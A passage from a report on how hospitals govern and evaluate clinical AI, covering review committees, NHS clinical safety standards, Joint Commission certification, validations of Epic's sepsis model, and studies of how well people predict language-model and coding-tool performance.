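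The gap may be closing for generative AI. After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. The difference for generative AI was only 3.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. If small hospitals have caught up in buying AI but not in evaluating it, their patients are more exposed to faults that nobody has looked for. This is unconfirmed, because nobody has published evaluation rates for 2025.

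Everson and colleagues examined whether hospitals that evaluated less also waited longer before adopting something new. They counted how many of three checks (for accuracy, for bias and after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals using such models | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
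|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that made all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started already than those that made only one (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6), after adjustment for other characteristics. The paper's summary states that hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already, but the table shows that hospitals that made all three checks were evenly split between the two.

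Everson and colleagues suggest that some hospitals with thorough evaluation are more cautious and wait for better evidence. That is plausible, but few hospitals made only one check. Hospitals that made none were also less likely to have started than those that made one, so caution is not the only reason for waiting.

The supplier of the electronic record seems to matter at least as much. Among hospitals using predictive models, 48% of those with models from their record supplier already used generative AI, compared with 12% of the rest. When a supplier adds a new tool to software a hospital already owns, the hospital can switch it on with little effort, so the timing depends largely on the supplier.

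### A committee's rules

The charter of Michigan Medicine's AI committee describes several checks that come before a vote. A staff member who wants a tool sends a request to the two co-chairs, who meet the requester to confirm the need is real. They then find out whether the hospital already has something similar or could buy it from an existing supplier. They also check that there will be clean, reliable data to test the tool on, and then present their findings to the full committee.

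The nine voting units are the informatics groups for physicians, nursing, pathology and radiology, along with the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, IT, and the quality group. Lawyers, compliance staff and the office of patient experience can attend as guests. This is a good spread of expertise, although nurses who work mainly on the wards depend on the nursing informatics unit to represent them.

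An endorsement means that the tool meets a demonstrated need, has a senior sponsor and a technical owner, does not introduce bias, and has good documentation. Most of these criteria establish who is responsible for the tool, not how well it will work. Evidence that a new model suits the hospital comes mainly from the six months when it runs in the background. The committee may let several similar models run at once and compare them. This should be more informative than comparing their makers' test reports, because every model is then tested on the same patients, with the same late blood tests.

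The committee meets for 90 minutes a month, about 18 hours a year. That is little time for a large health system's requests, so members must rely heavily on what the co-chairs prepare.

The unanimity rule also makes attendance important, because only six of the nine units must attend. If each unit independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a typical tool, the chance that nobody objects would be 63% (0.95⁹) with all nine present and 74% (0.95⁶) with six. Real objections are unlikely to be independent, but a tool that worries only the radiologists will still pass more easily in a month when they are away. A committee could avoid this by requiring a vote from the units whose patients or staff the tool affects.

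The charter says sponsors "should" seek endorsement before using a tool. The committee's main leverage is that the IT department looks to it for guidance before committing staff or money. That leverage works well for a model that engineers have to build and connect to the records, but less well for a feature that arrives in a routine software update and needs neither staff nor money.

Rules like these show how a committee intends to work. To judge its decisions, an outsider would need a list of the tools it reviewed, what it changed about each one, and what happened afterwards. UW Health's published counts provide some of this information. But the people who run these programmes wrote both accounts, and they have more reason to describe an orderly process than to publicise a tool they regret approving.

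### England's clinical safety officers

NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a standard usually called DCB0160, requires health and care organisations to assess the risks of the health software they put into use. Each organisation must assess the product in its own setting, including the risks of installing, updating and eventually removing it. One person, a clinical safety officer, must carry out the assessment, and that officer must be a clinician trained in digital safety. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to assess the product's design.

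Together, the standards create two successive reviews. The manufacturer can reuse one safety case (its documented argument that the product is safe) for every customer, but each hospital has to produce its own, even if another hospital has already assessed the same product.

The local review depends on the officer knowing enough about both the product and the hospital. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, write that the effective officers they have met understand the technology, have enough clinical experience to see how it will affect care, and are confident enough to challenge senior managers. Such officers come close to combining technical understanding and contextual authority. But officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it online. A good doctor could learn the standard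 in that time, but probably not how machine-learning models fail.

Oskrochi and colleagues also checked whether organisations were following the standards. In early 2025 they sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and regional planning boards in England. They received 204 replies, and 178 organisations reported how many digital health products they used. The total was 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The results cover digital health products in general, including but not limited to AI tools.

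| Safety documents on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---:|
| Manufacturer's and local assessments | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's assessment only | 8.7% |
| Local assessment only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. The average organisation had both documents for 34.7% of its products, about twice the share across all deployments. Organisations with many products must therefore have done worse than those with few. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and the one with the most products had 50.

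An organisation that lacks a document may still have considered the risks. Some organisations had used a product since before the standards existed, and one said that its suppliers had not provided the manufacturer's assessment despite requests. Organisations also disagreed about what to count. Hospital trusts and similar providers reported between 3 and 1,115 products, and one organisation thought the rules covered only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Such narrow definitions would make compliance look better than it is.

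A council of safety officers has argued that old software that has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues question this, citing QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, as a counterexample. An error in matching the codes in one supplier's records system to the calculator gave patients the wrong scores. It affected more than 260,000 people and went unnoticed through seven years of apparently normal use. Nobody would have found it by checking only the calculator or only the records.

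An organisation can meet the requirement for a safety case without properly reviewing the system for local use. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of any safety case, but they mention organisations that barely adapted a template or copied another organisation's case without changing it to suit their own circumstances.

### Why compliance is low

The same researchers later analysed organisations' written comments and their safety officers' hours, and BMJ Group's press release of August 2026 gives the main results. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, while the planning boards had 0.4. In the 2025 study, the average hospital trust or similar provider used 107 products, so each full-time officer would cover about 80. The ratio is rough because the two averages come from slightly different groups, but it suggests that most officers cannot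 examine every product closely and keep each assessment up to date.

The true capacity is probably lower still, because many officers fit the role around other duties. At 11 organisations it was part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's. Someone that senior can stop a purchase but has little time to examine the product, while a junior officer with plenty of time would lack the authority to stop it. Organisations could have one person investigate and another decide, provided the person deciding reads the investigator's findings.

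The researchers found three causes of low compliance besides treating the role as an extra duty: people misunderstood the standards, governance was immature and assurance processes did not work well. These explanations come from short written answers, and the researchers acknowledge that interviews would have given more detail.

Weak enforcement is another likely cause. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but nobody monitors compliance centrally. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than having to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow revised standards to require compliance and to cover IT suppliers as well.

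NHS England accepts that the current versions of both standards do not adequately address AI, and it is revising them. A public consultation closed in September 2026. In 11 focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all supported keeping the requirements mandatory, and there was wide support for stricter rules on riskier products. Such rules would help overstretched officers spend less time on a booking system and more on a sepsis program. But they would achieve little if organisations lack the staff to follow them and no inspector checks compliance.

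### US guidance and certification

The United States has no equivalent national requirement for a safety officer, but hospitals now have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits many of them. In September 2025 it published Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with a coalition of health-care organisations, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance has seven elements:

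- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety problems
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The guidance recommends that someone with technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available", lead the use of AI tools. The governance group could also include executives, clinicians, specialists in compliance, IT, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and people who reflect the needs of affected staff and patients. The hospital's board should receive regular updates. The suggested membership covers both technical and domain expertise, but "could include" allows a hospital to omit the clinicians or the patients, and the guidance does not specify who should have a vote.

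Its advice on buying is more concrete. Hospitals should ask a vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. A refusal would be useful to know about. The contract should specify who will monitor the tool once it is in use, and the hospital and vendor should have a way to tell each other about updates and faults.

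The Joint Commission launched a certification programme based on this guidance in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The coalition had released detailed playbooks the week before, on topics that include oversight committees, risk assessments and the supervision of vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). Any health-care organisation may apply for the certificate, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the programme does not validate or certify individual products.

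In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its press release lists what the Joint Commission evaluated, such as governance, monitoring and staff training, but not which tools the network had turned down or altered. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for finding faults, but the certificate would be much more informative if inspectors also checked whether the committee had noticed the important problems with a few approved tools. They could also submit a test case with a known fault that takes both technical and local knowledge to find.

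The first hospitals to volunteer for certification are likely to be those with the strongest programmes. If certified hospitals later have fewer AI incidents, that may be because they were better to begin with. They might also report more incidents than other hospitals because their staff know how to report them.

### What small hospitals can do

A hospital with 25 beds is unlikely to employ a data scientist, let alone fill nine voting units. The Joint Commission and its partner accept that AI governance does not need a separate team, and they advise using existing quality, patient safety and compliance groups where possible. This advice is sensible for the work that depends on local knowledge. One experienced nurse in a small hospital may know its wards, laboratory hours and night staffing better than any committee in a large hospital knows its own. But the small hospital usually has to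 find technical expertise elsewhere.

The guidance allows a hospital to use the vendor's own tools or a contractor for monitoring. A vendor understands its product, but it has an interest in the results and may not know what to look for on the ward. A hospital that relies on a vendor's dashboard should at least be able to see the underlying counts, such as how many patients with sepsis the program missed, and compare some of them with its own records.

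Small hospitals could also share a reviewer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a proper review takes 30 hours to examine the product and 10 to check it against local conditions. Ten hospitals working separately would spend 400 hours. If they shared the product examination and each did its own local check, they would spend 30 + (10 × 10) = 130 hours. They could also afford a more expert examiner together than any of them could alone. The saving in hours will be large whenever most of the work is the same everywhere, as it often is in drug reviews.

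English researchers have proposed something similar. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central and preferably public database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for trusts to share local assessments and warn each other quickly about incidents. The follow-up study recommends combining central assessment with local management of risks. A busy hospital may treat the shared assessment as the whole review, as some trusts already do when they copy another organisation's safety case. To guard against this, the sharing scheme could require a hospital to record its local checks before its approval counts as complete.

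Sharing data also lets small hospitals test a tool reliably, which they can't do alone because they see too few patients. Suppose a hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis in a year and the tool detects 16 of them, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the tool could be poor or excellent. If ten such hospitals combined their data and the tool detected 160 of their 200 patients, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

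The pooled figure can hide a hospital where the program works badly. The same 160 detections could consist of 148 out of 180 patients (82%) at nine of the hospitals and 12 out of 20 (60%) at the tenth. With so few patients, the tenth hospital's result might be bad luck, and a central analyst can't tell whether it is. Staff there might be able to explain it, for example if the missed patients fell ill at night, when their blood samples were still in a van. The shared reviewers should send each hospital its own figures along with the average, and ask its staff whether anything about the missed patients looks familiar.

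For some tools, even shared review may not be enough. The guidance suggests checking more often when a tool influences clinical decisions and less often when it only helps with paperwork. A small hospital could apply the same principle when buying tools. It might accept a program that drafts visit notes, which the doctor reads and corrects straight away, and decline a sepsis alert until a partner can help monitor it. If the alert would have saved lives, declining it harms patients, so outside help is most valuable for tools that a small hospital needs but cannot check alone. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a federal programme for rural health care could pay for some of this capacity. The money would achieve more if it paid for reviewers whom several hospitals could share, and for nurses at each hospital to spend a few hours working with them.

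## Experiments and field studies on predicting AI performance in a setting

A committee that approves a sepsis alert is predicting that the alert will work well enough in the committee's hospital. Members usually base this prediction on the developer's test results and their own judgement. Researchers have compared developers' figures with local results most thoroughly for a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to about half of US hospitals. Fewer studies cover general-purpose AI, but some directly test how well people predict what a model will do.

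### Epic's sepsis model in 2021

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

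Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the sepsis prediction model on their own patients and measured an AUC of only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 843 cases the model caught, which limits how many patients the alerts could have helped.

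Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to the University of Michigan. Epic's developers had counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. They had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis had little clinical value. To spot the problem beforehand, a committee would have needed someone who read the definition in the test report and someone who knew how often doctors notice sepsis late.

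### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that a hospital can train further on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

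| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who set off the alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

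Epic's own tests of the new version had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, so the developer's forecast was much more accurate this time. The new version also outperformed the original at all four systems, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

But a hospital can't tell from the AUC where to set the alert or how many false alarms to expect. Michigan needed an alert score of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have missed more than 40% of them if it had copied Emory's score of 37.

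Correcting for how common sepsis is would not have been enough either. Using Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with its own sepsis rate, MetroHealth would have expected about 6% of alerts to be correct. The actual figure was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms among MetroHealth's patients.

The last row of the table shows a real problem similar to the imaginary one with the sepsis program and the laboratory van. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without the alert, because they were already very ill on arrival.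 The number of patients affected depends partly on how quickly each hospital can get a blood count.

### Why local results differ

The model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department (72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon). Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a complicated hospital stay.

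The mix of patients can also make a model look better than it is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained copy of the second version that ran silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89. But 68% of these patients went home from the emergency department, and patients with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are fairly easy to tell from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom an alert would be more useful.

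Even one hospital can contain several settings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. These percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because a service with fewer patients will produce fewer significant results even if the links are equally strong. The machine-learning models maintained their performance better across services than simple scoring rules did, but a committee still has good reason to ask for results for each service before it approves an alert for the whole hospital.

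Hospitals and researchers also record sepsis in different ways. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 with a definition common in research, 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 with the one public health officials use to track cases. The share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. Two vendors using different definitions could therefore report quite different accuracy for equally good products.

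The choice of what to count can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local training, at three hospitals near Boston. Judging each hospital stay by its highest score, and looking only at the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. Judging each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are probably closer to a nurse's experience, since she has to decide about each alert when it appears, without knowing which score will be the highest.

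These results also leave the value of local training unclear. The model at Tuttle's hospitals, which had no local training, did about as well as locally trained models elsewhere when scored over the whole stay. It did much worse on individual predictions than the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham, which scored 0.84 over eight hours. The patients and methods differed, so a hospital would learn more by running both versions silently on the same patients.

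Staff response is harder to predict from a test report. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert they consider false, and Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts just when patients were about to develop sepsis. Muting may still be necessary on a ward where staff cannot cope with the alarms, but the committee should test the alert with muting switched on.

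Staff responses to an alert can also change its measured accuracy. The research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help create a sepsis case that counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live, so this effect was probably small at their sites.

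### Repeated local evaluation

Because hospitals differ so much, Wong and colleagues recommend that each one test the model on its own patients. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they do this for most of their models. But a single test can go out of date, so the proposal for repeated local evaluation is to test a system before launch, at intervals afterward, and after important changes, much as stewardship teams review antibiotics a few days after they are first prescribed.

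For a sepsis alert, the committee would choose a definition of sepsis, run the model silently and set the alert score from the results. It would also decide in advance which results would lead it to change or withdraw the alert, such as the alert catching fewer than half of sepsis cases in a quarter. After launch, staff would repeat the measurements on recent patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated accuracy for each week of their silent test, which lasted more than five months and included about 240 sepsis cases a week, and found no decline. A small hospital would have far fewer cases and could instead review each missed case by hand.

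Repeated tests of a live alert are also harder to interpret than the first silent test. If the alert leads doctors to treat an infection early, some patients may never become ill enough to count as having sepsis. Their alerts will look false even though the alerts worked as the hospital intended.

For systems that produce text, the hospital first needs a way to score the output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Canvas Medical did this for Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to consultations and updates the patient's record. Twenty clinicians reviewed 823 cases, most of them real. For each case, two clinicians independently wrote criteria for a good note. The company could then run every new version of the tool on the same cases and score the results.

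The team tested seven versions. Through the first four, changes to the instructions and the structure of the output made almost no difference, and the median score stayed at 83% to 84%. In the fifth, the team updated the underlying language models, and the median rose to about 95%. The 25th-percentile score also rose, from 58% to 81%. A committee that had approved the fourth version would have had a substantially different product after the update, and a later update could make some notes worse.

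Most of the cost came at the start, when the clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria. Testing each version cost about $3,600 in computing, so a hospital that has a good set of cases can afford to repeat the test often. Invented cases are cheaper, but the clinicians recognized 86% of them as invented, often because the speakers took turns too neatly. A tool that does well on such conversations may do worse when a patient and her daughter talk over each other.

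The scoring missed some things that matter to doctors. Several clinicians found it hard to write criteria for treatment plans, which depend heavily on judgement. Live use exposed other faults, such as a note that attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Complaints of this kind fell after the team rewrote its instructions on identifying speakers and changed the speech-recognition service. The share of users' comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, but there were only 107 comments, and disappointed clinicians may have stopped sending them. Canvas employees led the study, so a hospital would want to repeat some of the scoring itself.

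### Guessing from one answer to the next

With a general-purpose system, the people who use it decide which tasks to give it, and they often decide after seeing it do something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences. They write a model's performance in use as

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

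Here *x* is a question, *f* is the model, *h* is the share of the model's work that consists of that question, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In a benchmark, *h* is the same for every model, but in ordinary use it depends on what people think the model can do.

A more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its users know this and give it nothing else, so all its answers are correct. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People normally learn single-variable calculus first, so its users reasonably assume that it can do all three. If they give it equal amounts of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

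The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people make such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to lead people to revise their estimates, and trained a small language model to predict the revisions.

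They used these predictions to compare eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Alpaca, Mistral, StripedHyena and three sizes of Llama 2. They scored each model on how well people's expectations matched its answers. The score penalised misplaced trust more heavily for cautious users, who would rely on a model only when very confident in it. The table gives scores for three of the models, and higher scores are better.

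| Confidence a user needs before relying on the model | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (largest) | Alpaca |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 was clearly the best. When they mattered a great deal, it came last of the eight models, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. But the differences in the bottom row are tiny and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact order may be partly chance. The models are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this could make the remaining mistakes harder to anticipate.

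A committee watching a vendor's demonstration may make the same kind of guess. If its members see an assistant write an excellent discharge letter, they may assume that it can also check the doses in the letter. The largest Llama 2 model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which few people would expect of an economist. Vafa and colleagues also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). A committee would therefore probably learn more by asking to see the system's failures, which vendors have little reason to include in a demonstration.

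### Capable models and ordinary users

A model that can give the right answer may still not help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each group provided 600 responses.

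The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than participants with a model. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the comparison group.

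The table shows roughly where correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the whole scenario. Users had often told them too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at picking the correct ones.

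Testing the models alone would also have been a poor way to choose between them. Command R+ had the lowest score for naming conditions when it worked alone and the highest in conversation. The conversation scores had margins of error of about six points either way, so Command R+'s lead may not be real, but Llama 3 no longer had the advantage it had shown when working alone.

Two tests without human participants also failed to predict the results. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. In the second, the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on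 different scenarios than real people did.

Participants were only pretending to be ill, and a frightened patient might give more detail or less. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. A newer model that asks good questions could plausibly recover many of the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors do this by taking a history. In a 1975 study it cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects unsafe plans and leaves a useful summary for the clinician who takes over. A hospital could check all three in a small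 pilot of a patient chatbot.

The problem persists even when users are trained. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. The AI did better alone than with the doctors in both studies.

### Adapting the tool to the clinic

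These results suggest that someone has to design how people use a capable model, not that the model is bound to disappoint in practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, went through several versions of its software. It began with fixed decision trees that reminded clinicians about some common conditions. These rules were too limited for the wide range of patients its clinicians saw each day, so Penda built an assistant on a large language model.

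Penda saw some improvements in care after clinicians received the assistant's feedback. It also concluded that the tool needed to intervene at key moments in a visit without giving clinicians too many alerts, and that its developers had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use it. With these lessons, its quality team felt confident enough to develop the next version, AI Consult. Penda described the early improvements qualitatively, so they are weak evidence of how much patients benefited. Its experience is better evidence that a trial can show whether a disappointing tool has a weak model or just interrupts people at the wrong time.

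A committee that treats its first decision as final could easily have rejected the early assistant for poor uptake, or approved it for its good advice and never fixed the interruptions. Penda could also change the software, which many hospitals cannot do. A hospital that buys a finished product may only be able to choose who sees the alerts and when, so it has more reason to test the workflow before signing the contract.

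### Forecasting AI's effect on one's own work

The people who will use a system know the work best, so an institution might ask them to predict how much it will help. The most careful test of such predictions involved software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It covered 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

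| Estimate of AI's effect on the time a task takes | Change |
|---|---:|
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, and they did not notice. The true increase in time could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the forecasts. The developers knew their projects well, but fewer than half had used Cursor before. They had more experience with the setting than with the tool, as nurses would when a new alert is introduced.

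The developers' estimate after finishing is the more troubling one for approval committees, because hospitals that pilot a tool often ask users whether it saved them time. The developers had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Timing a sample of tasks with and without the tool would take more effort but be much more reliable.

The slowdown found in the first study is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and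 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

Hospitals could have the same problem. Once staff depend on a note-writing tool, few will volunteer to go back to typing, and those who do may be the ones who found the tool least useful. A committee that wants a fair comparison should therefore run it early, for example by introducing the tool to wards in random order.

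Some evidence suggests that users are better at predicting where AI will help than how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates. If it is real, a committee could ask staff which tasks to try first, then measure the benefit instead of relying on their estimates of it.

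More recent figures suggest much larger gains for some users. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could get done, although some of his colleagues disagreed. The estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. Becker and colleagues had avoided measuring output by the amount of code because AI can write longer code that does the same job. Even so, a committee that rejected coding tools in 2025 because of the first trial should have reconsidered them within a year.

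### Mixed panels and single professions

None of these studies compares a mixed panel with a panel of only technical people or only clinicians judging the same system. In the closest comparisons, each group judges separately. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten members of the public rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The public rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

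The physicians were better judges of medical accuracy, but the public tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. A hospital that asked only physicians might choose the most accurate chatbot and discover later that patients couldn't understand it. The study was small, and the public raters were mostly young women in Europe, who may find such answers easier to read than many hospital patients would.

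The forecasts in METR's study show a limit to what combining opinions can achieve. The machine-learning experts, who understood the technology, and the developers, who knew the projects, both expected AI to save time, though the developers' forecast was closer. Any average of the two forecasts would have predicted a saving of between 24% and 38%, but AI made the work slower. Discussion could have helped only if it had brought out a convincing reason to expect a slowdown, and nobody tested whether it would.

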